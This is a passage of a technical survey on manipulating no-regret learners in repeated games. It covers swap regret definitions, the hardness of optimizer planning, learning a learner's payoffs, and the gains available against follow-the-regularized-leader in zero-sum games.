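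Swap regret assigns a substitute to each pure plan, so it depends on how the learner's behaviour is split into pure plans. Suppose the learner's payoff is $y(x_1-x_2)$, and the optimizer sets $y=-1$ for 500 rounds and $y=1$ for the next 500. The learner plays (1/2, 1/2) throughout and earns 0. If it mixes "always no" and "always yes" in every round, $y$ averages 0 for each plan, and no substitute would have helped. If it instead switches to mixing (1, 0) and (0, 1) after round 500, it could have earned 1 in every round by substituting (0, 1) for both of the early plans and (1, 0) for (0, 1). Its swap regret is therefore 0 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, although its observable behaviour is the same in both.

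Researchers have proposed several definitions that deal with this ambiguity in different ways:

| Swap regret | How it treats mixed plans | Does keeping it low prevent manipulation? | Can a learner keep it low efficiently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | applies one linear rule directly to every mixed plan | no | yes |
| Profile | splits the average joint play in the way that gives the least regret | yes | yes |
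| Polytope | splits each round's mixed plan in the way that gives the least regret | yes | no efficient method known |
| Normal-form | uses the pure plans that the learner actually mixed | yes | not in general |

For any record of play, each kind of regret is at least as large as the one above it, and the differences can grow in proportion to $T$. All four are equal in a simple table of actions. The obstacle for normal-form swap regret is the previous section's lower bound for games with several moves.

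### What a linear rule misses

Mansour and colleagues prove that low linear swap regret is necessary for resistance. They also found, by computer search, a game in which it is not sufficient. The learner again answers 0 or 1 in two situations. The optimizer's action determines the right answers, and the learner gets a point for each one it gives. The optimizer's own payoffs are as follows:

| Optimizer's action | Right answers | Learner plays (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
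|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0) | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| B | (0,1) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| C | (1,0) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| D | (0,0) | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.12 |

The optimizer's best commitment is an even mixture of C and D. The learner's best response, with the tie broken in the optimizer's favour, is (1,0), which earns the optimizer 0.74. But if the optimizer plays A, B, C and D for a quarter of the game each, while the learner plays (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the optimizer averages 0.7575.

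The learner is right in every round of the first three quarters and wrong in both situations throughout the last quarter. Over 1,000 rounds, replacing (1,1) with (0,0) would have gained it 500 points. No linear rule can make only that replacement, because the midpoint between (0,0) and (1,1) is also the midpoint between (0,1) and (1,0). A linear rule that leaves three corners in place must therefore leave the fourth in place too. Mansour and colleagues found that none of the other linear rules would have helped, so the learner's linear swap regret is zero.

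### Profile swap regret

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compute regret from the average joint play. If $x_t$ is the learner's mixed plan in round $t$ and $y_t$ is the optimizer's, this average is

$$\phi=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_t\otimes y_t .$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in $x_t$ by every number in $y_t$, so $\phi$ is a table of average products. This table is enough to compute both players' average payoffs, because payoffs are linear in each player's mixed plan.

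Next, write $\phi$ as a weighted average of pairs, $\phi=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(x_k\otimes y_k)$. These pairs need not have occurred in any round. For each pair, work out how much the learner would gain by best-responding to $y_k$. Profile swap regret is the total gain under the split that makes it smallest:

$$\mathrm{ProfSwapReg}(\phi)=T\cdot\min\sum_k\lambda_k\Bigl[\max_{x}u_L(y_k,x)-u_L(y_k,x_k)\Bigr].$$

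To see what this allows, change the last example so that the optimizer plays A again in the last quarter instead of D. The learner has then played (0,0) against A for a quarter of the game and (1,1) against A for another quarter. Together these have the same average as (0,1) and (1,0) against A for a quarter each:

| Share of the game | What happened | Another record with the same average |
|---|---|---|
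| 1/4 | (0,0) against A | (0,1) against A |
| 1/4 | (0,1) against B | (0,1) against B |
| 1/4 | (1,0) against C | (1,0) against C |
| 1/4 | (1,1) against A | (1,0) against A |

In the record on the right, the learner uses (0,1) against an even mixture of A and B, and (1,0) against an even mixture of A and C. Both are best responses, so profile swap regret is zero. The learner still made a mistake in every round of the last quarter, and its polytope swap regret is 500 over 1,000 rounds. But no optimizer could profit from this mistake, whatever the optimizer's payoffs, because it earns the same on both records and, on the right-hand one, can't earn more than the Stackelberg value against either of the learner's plans.

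The same argument proves that any learner whose profile swap regret grows more slowly than $T$ is safe from manipulation. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also prove the converse. The tables with zero profile swap regret form a convex set, and the Stackelberg value is the most the optimizer can earn anywhere in that set. If an optimizer can steer the average play to a point that stays outside the set, some flat surface separates that point from the set. An optimizer whose payoff is the height above this surface earns more at that point than anywhere in the set, and so more than the Stackelberg value. The proof changes only the optimizer's payoffs, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient for each fixed set of actions and learner payoffs.

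### Hard to measure, but easy to keep low

Computing the profile swap regret of a given record is NP-hard even in games with private information, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Mansour and colleagues had already shown that even approximating the Stackelberg value closely is NP-hard in these games. That value is a maximum over the zero-regret set, and an efficient way to measure a record's distance from the set would also give an efficient way to find the maximum.

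Yet Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient learner whose profile swap regret is at most of order $\sqrt T$. Both results can hold because the learner never has to measure its regret, which would require someone with only the finished record to search for a favourable split. The learner chooses its own plans, so it can steer the record toward the zero-regret set during play.

Their learner uses linear tests. A test is valid if every pair of an optimizer's action and a best response to it passes. Deciding whether a test is valid can be hard. It is easier to check whether some mixed plan passes the test whatever the optimizer does, so the learner does that instead. If such a plan exists, the learner plays it. If not, the optimizer has an action against which every plan fails the test, including the best response. The test is therefore invalid, and the learner can rule it out along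 with many similar ones.

If both players' mixed plans are scaled to have length at most 1, the average play in the version without this shortcut ends up within $2/\sqrt T$ of the zero-regret set after $T$ rounds. If the learner's plan is described by $d_L$ numbers and the optimizer's by $d_O$, the optimizer can gain at most $2\sqrt{d_Ld_O/T}$ per round over the Stackelberg value. With ten numbers each and a million rounds, this limit is 0.02 per round. The efficient version has a bound of the same order.

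### A simpler algorithm, one round at a time

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, replace the search through tests with *response-based approachability*, a method Bernstein and Shimkin published in 2015. An approachability algorithm steers an average toward a target set. The response-based kind gradually constructs a point in the set and keeps the average close to it.

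The learner keeps two running totals. The actual total adds up $(r_t\otimes x_t,\ r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the list of numbers that determines what each plan would have earned in round $t$. The reference total adds up imaginary rounds in which the learner best-responded. Let $D$ be the actual total minus the reference total. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The learner solves a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent. The opponent chooses payoffs $r$ to make the product of $D$ with $(r\otimes x,\ r)$ as large as possible, and the learner chooses a mixed plan $x$ to keep it small.
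2. It plays its solution $x_t$ in the real game.
3. It takes the imaginary opponent's solution $r^*_t$, finds a best response to it, and adds this pair to the reference total.
4. It observes the real payoffs $r_t$, adds the real pair to the actual total and updates $D$.

By the minimax theorem, the real pair's product with $D$ is at most the reference pair's. The change in $D$ is therefore at right angles to $D$ or points partly against it, so by Pythagoras the squared length of $D$ grows by at most the squared length of the change. If no pair is longer than $B$, each change has length at most $2B$. After $T$ rounds, the length of $D$ is then at most $2B\sqrt T$, and the real and reference averages differ by at most $2B/\sqrt T$. The reference average consists entirely of best responses, so it has zero profile swap regret.

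The smallest possible case shows the mechanics. Suppose that the learner chooses a number $x$ between −1 and 1 and earns $r\,x$, where $r$ is also between −1 and 1. Then $D$ has just two entries, and the learner chooses $x$ to bring $D_1x+D_2$ as close to zero as it can. If $r$ is 1 for three rounds, one way of breaking the ties leaves $D$ at (−1, 1). Now $r$ switches to −1:

| Round | $D$ before | Learner plays | Reference pair ($r^*$, best response) | $D$ after |
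|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| 5 | (−3, −1) | −1/3 | adds nothing, since $r^*=0$ | (−2.67, −2) |
| 6 | (−2.67, −2) | −3/4 | adds nothing, since $r^*=0$ | (−1.92, −3) |
| 7 | (−1.92, −3) | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1.92, −3) |

By round 7 the learner has switched completely. With the same tie-breaking rule, it would have switched just as fast after 500 rounds of $r=1$, because the reference total grows with the actual total and $D$ stays at (−1, 1). A mean-based learner would have needed about 500 rounds to switch.

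The algorithm also limits linear swap regret. Anagnostides and colleagues get a bound of order $d\sqrt T$, where $d$ is how many numbers it takes to describe a mixed plan. The previous efficient method had a bound of order $d^4\sqrt T$. They also prove that no learner can do better than order $d\sqrt T$ in every game once $T$ is large. Unlike the profile guarantee, their bound requires rescaling the set of plans once before the game, which may be slow if the set has no explicit description.

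### Learners that see only their own payoffs

The algorithm just described is *game-agnostic* because it receives what each of its plans would have earned but not what the optimizer did. A *game-aware* learner also receives the optimizer's mixed plan and information about how that plan affects payoffs. This extra information changes the condition for resistance in games with private information or several moves, but not in games that are a simple table of actions.

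In Mansour and colleagues' game, the optimizer's actions A and D have the same best responses, so a game-agnostic learner can't distinguish them. It would treat the sequence A, B, C, D as A, B, C, A and calculate zero regret from the rearranged record. But the rearrangement is valid only if the optimizer plays the same action in the first and last quarters. When the optimizer plays D in the last quarter, the learner's profile swap regret is 500 over 1,000 rounds, and the optimizer earns more than the Stackelberg value.

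Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that game-agnostic learning is enough for the profile guarantee when different optimizer actions always produce different payoffs for the learner, because the learner can then infer the action from its payoff. In other games, if the learner can observe the optimizer's mixed plans, it can run the same four steps with those plans in place of the payoffs.

A game-agnostic learner needs low polytope swap regret to be safe in every game with its set of plans. To prove this, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues take any sequence of payoffs and build a game in which the optimizer has a different action for each round. The learner then can't rearrange its plans across rounds. It can only split each round's mixed plan, as polytope swap regret allows, so the two measures agree.

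Rubinstein and Zhao proved in 2024 that low polytope swap regret is necessary and sufficient for a learner to be safe in games with private information, if the optimizer can have as many actions as the proof requires. They also pointed out that when the number of actions is fixed, some learners with high polytope swap regret are still safe. The sequence A, B, C, A shows how this can happen.

A learner that can't see the optimizer's actions is therefore at a serious disadvantage. The known way to keep polytope swap regret low is to run a no-swap-regret algorithm on all the pure plans, which is practical with two or three possible values but not with ten. Seeing the actions is also hard, because the theory assumes that the learner observes the optimizer's whole mixed plan after each round. A poker player sees only the moves an opponent made with the cards they held, and would also need to know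 how the opponent would have played every other hand.

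## What the optimizer must know and compute

The plans in the earlier sections assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs, what kind of rule the learner follows, and when the game will end. They also assume that the game is long enough for the rule to show in the learner's behavior, and that the optimizer can find a good plan. Few real counterparts have all of these advantages, and some matter much more than others.

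### The learner's rule

The optimizer needs to know that the learner is mean-based, but it doesn't need the learner's exact formula. A single schedule can work against every mean-based learner, though the same schedule can lose heavily against a no-swap-regret learner.

Knowing only that the learner has no external regret can also mislead an optimizer, as Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, show with this game:

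| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players spend half the game on Up and Z and the other half on Down and Y. The optimizer averages 2. The learner averages 1/2, which is also what it would have earned by always playing X or always playing Y, so it has no external regret. Brown and colleagues construct a no-regret learner that plays this way. It follows an agreed schedule and switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the optimizer breaks the schedule too often. A mean-based learner would almost never play Z, because X or Y always has a higher total payoff, so the optimizer could average no more than about 1 against it.

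### Finding the best plan

Even an optimizer that knows everything still has to solve the control problem. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, were the first to prove that this can be intractable. In their games, deciding whether the optimizer can earn $T$ points in $T$ rounds or at most $T-1$ is as hard as finding a route through a network that visits every node once and returns to the start. The result is narrow because the two outcomes differ by only one point and the learner uses follow-the-leader, which is not a no-regret algorithm.

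*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* extended the hardness to multiplicative weights and to losses that grow with $T$. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then covered mean-based learners in general and let the optimizer play mixtures. All three results assume that P ≠ NP:

| | Learner | Optimizer plays | Size of the games | Loss that no efficient method can always avoid |
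|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assos and colleagues | follow the leader | single actions | $n$ actions, $n/2+1$ rounds | 1 point in total |
| *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* | multiplicative weights with learning rate $T^{\alpha-1}$, for any fixed $\alpha$ in (0, 1] | single actions | at most $T^\beta$ actions each, for any fixed $\beta$ in (0, 1] | a fixed fraction of $T$ |
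| Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis | any mean-based learner whose $\gamma$ shrinks at least as fast as some fixed power of $1/T$ | single actions or mixtures | at most $T^\beta$ actions each | a fixed fraction of $T$ |

The newest proof uses a game built from a network of $N$ points, some pairs of which are connected. For each point $v$, the learner has an action $b_v$, and the optimizer can *activate* $v$ or *harvest* it. The optimizer earns 1 when it harvests $v$ while the learner plays $b_v$, and nothing otherwise. Activating $v$ raises the total of $b_v$ by 1, and harvesting $v$ lowers it by 1. The learner also has a neutral action that always yields 0 and an alarm action for each connected pair. An alarm's total rises whenever the optimizer activates either point in its pair.

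The optimizer starts with $100N$ rounds of a setup action that pushes all these totals down, except that of the neutral action. Suppose it then works on two connected points, $v$ and $u$:

| | Total of $b_v$ | Total of $b_u$ | Total of the pair's alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| After setup | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| After activating $v$ for 150 rounds | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| After harvesting $v$ for 50 rounds | 0 | −100 | 0 |
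| After activating $u$ for 150 rounds | 0 | 50 | 150 |

The optimizer earns about 50 from $v$ but nothing from $u$, because the learner now plays the alarm. (Each point also has its own alarm, which stops the optimizer from earning from one point for too long.) To earn the most, the optimizer must find the largest set of points with no connections among them, a problem known to be hard even to approximate. Mixing doesn't help. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show how to read such a set off the optimizer's running totals of activation and setup, even when these are fractions. Any efficient method for making good plans would therefore also find large sets of this kind efficiently.

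Computing a plan close to the best one is hard, but an optimizer can profit from a plan that is far from the best. In the game just described, the best fixed commitment earns $1/(2N+4)$ per round, or just under 150 over $300N$ rounds. Using four unconnected points earns about 200, and trying every combination finds such points quickly. The loss from using an efficient method may also be small. For multiplicative weights with a suitable starting record, *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* rules out efficient methods that always get more than 1,069/1,070 of the best total, but an efficient method might still get 99%.

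Planning is also easy in the sales and contracts described earlier, and in several other kinds of game:

- Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer can play its best commitment throughout. It finds this by solving one linear program for each of the learner's actions.
- If the players' interests are exactly opposed and the optimizer can simulate the learner, it can simply best-respond in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that this falls short of the best plan by at most the learner's regret.
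- If the learner remembers only a few rounds, an algorithm by Masoumian and Wright finds a good plan efficiently.
- If the optimizer has few actions, it can search all the possible states. The state of multiplicative weights depends only on how often the optimizer has played each action. With two actions and 1,000 rounds there are about 500,000 combinations, and a computer can work backwards through them to find the best sequence. With ten actions there are about $3\times10^{23}$.

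The hardness results require very precisely chosen payoffs and games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether planning stays hard after small random changes to the payoffs.

### Finding out the learner's payoffs

An optimizer such as a seller or an employer often doesn't know what the learner wants. If it could ask for the best response to any mixture, it could find a nearly optimal commitment with a number of questions polynomial in the size of the game, provided that no response is best only for a tiny share of mixtures. But a learner responds to the whole history of play, including the mixtures the optimizer tested earlier.

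Brown and colleagues construct games in which this makes a very large difference. The optimizer has $M$ actions. For each action $j$, the learner has two possible answers, one that gives it 1 and one that gives it 0, and the optimizer doesn't know which is which. The optimizer gets $j/M$ if the learner gives the first answer to action $j$, and 0 if it gives the second. The optimizer therefore wants to play the highest $j$ for which the learner prefers the first answer. For every pair of optimizer actions, the learner also has a *safety action*, which gives the learner 2/3 against either action in the pair and gives the optimizer 0.

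Suppose the optimizer plays action 1 for 100 rounds and sees the learner's answer. It then turns to action 2:

| Rounds of action 1 | Rounds of action 2 | Total of the good answer to 1 | Total of the good answer to 2 | Total of the safety action for 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

When the optimizer switches from action 1 to action 2, a mean-based learner keeps playing its old answer for about 50 rounds and then plays the safety action for about 150. It reveals its answer to action 2 only once the optimizer has played action 2 twice as often as action 1. The optimizer must then play action 3 for 400 rounds and action 4 for 800, and the number doubles with each further action. Seeing every answer takes about 100,000 rounds with ten actions and more than 100 billion with 30.

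A no-swap-regret learner reveals its answers much sooner. Suppose its swap regret never exceeds $\tau$. While the optimizer plays action 1, the safety action loses 1/3 per round compared with the good answer to action 1, so the learner can play it at most $3\tau$ times. In those rounds it earns 2/3 more than the good answer to action 2 would have, a credit of at most $2\tau$. After the optimizer switches to action 2, the safety action loses 1/3 per round compared with the good answer to action 2, so the learner can play it for at most $9\tau$ rounds before the credit is gone and its swap regret reaches $\tau$, however long the optimizer played action 1. Brown and colleagues show that the optimizer can find its best commitment in a number of rounds polynomial in $M$.

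So the learner that is safest from manipulation is also the easiest to learn from. In these games, an optimizer facing the mean-based learner needs at least exponentially many rounds even to get close to the Stackelberg value, let alone beat it. The theorem applies to one specially built mean-based learner, which rounds very small probabilities down to zero. Plain multiplicative weights always gives every action some probability, so an optimizer that could see the exact probabilities might learn more from it. Brown and colleagues also show that an optimizer can learn quickly from algorithms with low regret over every stretch of the game, such as online gradient descent, because its earlier actions soon stop affecting what these algorithms play.

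Probing the learner can also spoil the history of play that a manipulation depends on. In the three-action game with 1,000 rounds, suppose the optimizer opens with 50 rounds of Bottom to see what the learner does. The learner plays Mid, and the optimizer loses 100. It then loses another 100 over the 50 rounds of Top needed to move the learner off Mid. By then Left is 45 points behind Right, and bringing it level would mean losing another 900, as much as the optimizer could win back in the remaining rounds. Its best possible final total is now a loss of 200, whereas a fully informed optimizer earns 900.

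An optimizer can save time by considering only small changes to its current strategy. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025), in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent*, look for a commitment that no small change would improve much. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, under some assumptions about the game, the number of rounds needed to find one is polynomial in the size of the game for any fixed accuracy, but grows exponentially as the accuracy improves. Such a commitment may be far from the best. In the game of Brown and colleagues, committing to any single action meets this standard, including actions that earn the optimizer nothing.

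### Advice that may be wrong

An optimizer might instead start with a prediction of the learner, perhaps from a machine-learning model trained on similar opponents. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of advice: a prediction of the learner's payoffs, and a simulator that predicts the learner's next move from any history. It measures the error of the advice by how far the optimizer's payoff from the recommended commitment falls short of the Stackelberg value when the learner best-responds.

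An accurate simulator of the learner removes the exponential delay. If the simulator's error is at most $\delta$ and the simulated learner reaches low regret reasonably fast, the optimizer can get within $\delta+\varepsilon$ of the Stackelberg value after a polynomial total number of interactions with the simulator and the learner. The simulator accepts made-up histories, so the optimizer can start each query from a new one.

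Without a guarantee that the advice is good, following it can be dangerous. Handina and colleagues use a game with these payoffs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 1, −5 | −10, −1 |

The learner prefers Left as long as the optimizer plays Up at least two thirds of the time. The optimizer's best commitment is therefore to play Up with probability 2/3, which earns 1/3 per round. With slightly wrong payoff predictions, it plays Up with probability 0.7 instead and earns 0.3. If the probability had been too low by the same amount, at 0.63, the learner would have replied with Right and the optimizer would have lost about 3.7 per round.

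In a game this small, the optimizer can test the advice by playing Up with probability 0.65 for a while and then 0.75. If the learner responds differently to the two, the tipping point lies between them and the advice is nearly right. Handina and colleagues prove that in games where each player has two actions, an optimizer can get close to the Stackelberg value when the advice is good and keep its own external regret low when the advice is bad. The result holds against learners that have low regret over every long enough stretch of rounds.

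In larger games, no method can guarantee both against every no-regret learner. One difficulty is that a good commitment often earns less than a single fixed action would have earned against the same replies. In Conitzer's game, the optimizer earns about 2.5 per round by mixing, but would have earned 3 by always playing Up against those replies. The optimizer can't follow good advice there and also have low regret, so it must find out whether the advice is good. The proof uses a learner that steers any low-regret optimizer away from the actions that would reveal whether it is.

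Checking the advice may also take as many rounds as doing without it. If the learner guarantees low regret only over stretches of $\phi$ rounds, then in some games the optimizer needs a number of rounds at least proportional to the product of $\phi$ and the two players' action counts. With ten actions each and $\phi=1{,}000$, that is on the order of 100,000 rounds.

Handina and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for an optimizer that knows $\phi$ and a limit on the learner's regret over each stretch of play. The optimizer tries the advice, checks the results and returns to a low-regret algorithm if they are poor. It then earns at least as much as in *some* approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, and strictly more for some learners and some advice. A game can have many such equilibria, some of them poor for the optimizer, so this guarantee may be weak. In simulations of park rangers and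 elephant poachers, the optimizer gained from correct payoff predictions and fell back safely when they were wrong.

### Knowing when the game ends

In most of these plans, the optimizer gives up early payoffs for larger ones later, so it has to know how many rounds the game will last. In the three-action game, an optimizer that plans for 1,000 rounds has earned nothing if the game stops at round 550. If the game continues past round 1,000 and the optimizer keeps playing Bottom, it loses its whole profit of 900 by round 1,450.

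*Contracting with a Learning Agent* was the first work to study this problem, and it shows that the principal's advantage shrinks as it becomes less certain when the game will end. In the example with three levels of effort, the free-fall contract has earned the principal 100 more after 1,200 rounds than the best fixed contract, which earns 1/3 per round. If the game continues and the principal still pays nothing, the agent stops working, and the fixed contract catches up by round 1,500.

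The principal can protect its gain by paying a share of 1/3 from round 1,201 on. The agent then stays at the middle level of effort, and the principal earns 1/3 per round again. Its total lead stays at 100, so its average lead per round shrinks as the game goes on.

Now suppose the principal knows only that the game will last at least 1,200 rounds and at most some larger number. It can offer the opening share of 2/3 for more than 600 rounds, then nothing for an equally long period, then 1/3 until the end. Choosing the length to make the worst case as good as possible gives these guarantees against an agent that follows its totals exactly:

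| Latest possible end | Rounds at a share of 2/3 | Guaranteed gain over the best fixed contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 600 | 25% |
| 2,400 | 800 | 17% |
| 6,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 12,000 | 1,091 | 5% |

No other schedule avoids this decline. As long as the agent works at the highest level, its average share so far is at least 2/3, and the principal has earned at most 1/3 per round. To be ahead no matter when the game ends, the principal must therefore let the agent drop to a lower level before round 1,200 and keep it there. Each round at the highest level creates only 1/6 more than a round at the middle level, so the principal's lead can't exceed 200, however long the game lasts.

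An optimizer that can profit by repeating a loop needs to know less about when the game will end, because it can stop after any lap and keep what it has earned. A spiral is riskier because each lap takes longer than the last, and the game may end partway through the longest one.

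## Where the gain is small: opposed interests, two actions and noise

In some games, an optimizer can gain very little, however much it knows. Deng and colleagues prove that if the players' payoffs always add up to the same constant, or if the learner has only two actions, no plan against a no-regret learner can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount that grows linearly with the number of rounds.

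### Why low regret is enough in these games

Suppose the payoffs in every cell add up to $C$, and let $\bar\alpha$ be the optimizer's average mixture over the game. A learner with regret of at most $R$ earns at least $T\max_b u_L(\bar\alpha,b)-R$. The optimizer gets the rest of $CT$, so

$$\text{optimizer's total}\ \le\ T\min_b u_O(\bar\alpha,b)+R\ \le\ VT+R.$$

The last step holds because the learner's best response is the worst one for the optimizer. The Stackelberg value $V$ is therefore the most that any mixture can guarantee the optimizer.

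When the learner has two actions, 1 and 2, swap regret involves only three substitutions. Replacing 2 with 1 means playing 1 in every round, and replacing 1 with 2 means playing 2 in every round, so external regret already covers both. Exchanging the two actions gains exactly the sum of what those two substitutions gain. The learner's swap regret is therefore at most twice the bound on its external regret, and the protection that comes with low swap regret applies. The argument fails with three actions, because a learner that replaces one action with another may still be playing two different actions.

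The protection is stronger when payoffs add up to a constant. The learner then loses a point for every point the optimizer gains, so the optimizer's gain can't exceed the learner's regret. In the earlier two-action game with $e=0.01$, by contrast, the gain was about a hundred times the regret.

### Alternating in matching pennies

Regret still grows with $T$, so an optimizer can gain something even in a zero-sum game, where the constant is 0. Most of the work on these gains concerns *follow-the-regularized-leader*, a family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. In round $t$ the learner plays the mixture

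$$p_t=\arg\max_{p}\Bigl\{\eta\sum_b p(b)\,S_t(b)-h(p)\Bigr\},$$

where $S_t(b)$ is again the total past payoff of action $b$. The function $h$, the *regularizer*, is a penalty for concentrating on a few actions. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how much the totals count against that penalty, and a very high rate gives follow the leader. With $h(p)=\sum_b p(b)\ln p(b)$ the rule is multiplicative weights, and $\eta$ equals $\ln(1+\varepsilon)$ in the earlier notation. With $h(p)=\tfrac12\sum_b p(b)^2$, the Euclidean version, the learner drops an action completely once it trails by enough.

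In matching pennies each player picks Heads or Tails. The optimizer wins 1 from the learner if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The Stackelberg value is 0, and the optimizer secures it by playing each side half the time. Assos and colleagues show that it does better against multiplicative weights by simply alternating. With $\eta=0.1$ the game runs like this:

| Round | Learner's totals (Heads, Tails) | Learner's probability of Tails | Optimizer plays | Optimizer's expected payoff |
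|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | Heads | 0 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | 0.55 | Tails | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | Heads | 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1 | 0.55 | Tails | 0.10 |

After each round of Heads, the learner leans toward Tails, so the optimizer plays Tails next. This evens the totals again. The optimizer earns $\tanh(\eta)$ every two rounds, or about $\eta T/2$ in total.

The half-and-half schedule from the three-action game gains almost nothing here. If the optimizer plays Heads for 500 rounds and then Tails for 500, it loses almost 1 point per round for most of the first half, wins the points back in the second, and finishes 1 point ahead. Alternating between Heads and Tails earns about 50 points over the same 1,000 rounds.

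Assos and colleagues' analysis explains the difference. Imagine a learner that adjusts its probabilities continuously, even during a round. In a zero-sum game, the optimizer's earnings against it equal the fall in

$$\Phi(S)=\frac1\eta\ln\sum_b e^{\eta S(b)}.$$

Against a learner that adjusts continuously, the optimizer's earnings depend only on the learner's final totals, so an optimizer that varies its strategy earns no more than one that keeps a fixed mix of actions and reaches the same totals. A real learner adjusts only between rounds, and this delay gives the optimizer a small extra gain each round. The gain is largest when the totals for the learner's two actions are nearly tied, because the learner reacts most there, and an optimizer that alternates between actions collects it repeatedly.

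For payoffs between −1 and 1, these bonuses add up to at most $\eta T/2$, and the continuous part exceeds $VT$ by at most $(\ln N)/\eta$. The optimizer's total gain over the Stackelberg value is therefore at most

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

### Slow learners and jumpy learners

In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) show that an optimizer can reach gains of both these orders against the whole follow-the-regularized-leader family, not just multiplicative weights.

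The optimizer can earn the $1/\eta$ part simply by playing its safest mixture in every round and profiting while the learner is still trying bad actions. Suppose the learner in matching pennies has a third action, Forfeit, which loses 1 whatever the optimizer does. The learner plays Forfeit a third of the time at first and gradually gives it up, losing about $\ln(3/2)/\eta$, or $0.41/\eta$, in the process. If Forfeit lost only 0.1, the learner would take ten times as long to give it up and would lose the same amount in total. In general, this *passive* gain is of order $N_{\text{sub}}/\eta$, where $N_{\text{sub}}$ is the number of the learner's actions that are not best responses to the optimizer's mixture. The gain is zero in ordinary matching pennies and in rock-paper-scissors, where every action is a best response.

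The *active* gain from alternating is of order $\eta T$. An optimizer that alternates in the game with Forfeit gets both. Over a million rounds against multiplicative weights, it earns roughly this much:

| Learning rate | From Forfeit | From alternating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4,050 | 50 | 4,100 |
| 0.001 | 405 | 500 | 905 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 5,000 | 5,040 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 49,800 | 49,800 |

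A learner with a low rate keeps playing Forfeit for too long, and one with a high rate changes its play too much after every round. The learner does best with a rate of about 0.0009, where the losses from these two errors are equal and add up to about 900, or $0.9\sqrt T$. The best rate is of order $1/\sqrt T$ in longer games too, so the loss grows like $\sqrt T$.

For comparison, the half-and-half schedule earned about 870,000 in a million rounds of the three-action game, where the gain is linear. If the game runs a hundred times as long, a linear gain grows a hundredfold, but a gain of order $\sqrt T$ grows only tenfold. A gain of 900 in a million rounds is also hard to notice, because chance gives the total score in matching pennies a standard deviation of about 1,000 points over that many rounds. A single record of play would therefore barely distinguish an alternating optimizer from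 one that was merely lucky.

Alternating works in a zero-sum game if at least two of the learner's actions are best responses to the optimizer's safest mixture, and those two responses have different payoffs against some action in that mixture. The optimizer switches between two mixtures that average to the safest one but favour different responses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it can switch between (5/9, 2/9, 2/9) and (1/9, 4/9, 4/9), which average to one third for each action.

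*No Coin Left Behind* proves that this condition holds with high probability when payoffs are independent random draws, but the gain that the theorem guarantees is less than $10^{-17}\,\eta T$ when each player has 30 actions. In the paper's simulation of a random game of that size, however, both kinds of gain were plain within 10,000 rounds. Learners with the Euclidean regularizer lost less to the fixed mixture because they drop bad actions completely, but they lost more to alternation.

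The optimizer doesn't need to randomize to get either gain. In their paper on the complexity of strategizing, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis replace each mixture with a fixed sequence of single actions that can be computed efficiently. For the passive gain, only the final count of each action matters, and rounding the counts loses at most one point per action in the mixture. For the active gain, each count must stay within 1 of its target throughout the game, because a long run of one action would push the learner away from the tie.

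All these results assume that the learner sees the payoff every action would have given. The simulations also covered learners that see only the payoff of the action they chose and estimate the others, with 500 runs of 5,000 rounds for each setting. The passive gain was still visible in the typical run, but the gain from alternating was not. Noise in the estimates may have hidden that gain or removed it, and the simulations don't show which.

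### Noisy payoffs and falling rates

Learners often work from imperfect records. A goalkeeper may rely on inaccurate reports about where a kicker tends to shoot, and an advertising platform has to estimate how often people click. Learners that don't know how long a game will last also tend to lower their learning rate over time, often in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies both complications in zero-sum games. Its learner applies a falling rate $\eta_t$ to totals that contain random errors, and the optimizer commits to a plan without ever seeing those errors.

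A falling rate almost eliminates the passive gain. The learner discards bad actions early, while its rate is still high. With $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$ and no noise, a multiplicative-weights learner loses only about 1.3 points to Forfeit, however long the game lasts. The paper proves that any fixed mixture earns at most a constant above the Stackelberg value under fairly mild conditions on the noise and the regularizer. (Some regularizers give up bad actions so slowly that the passive gain can still grow.)

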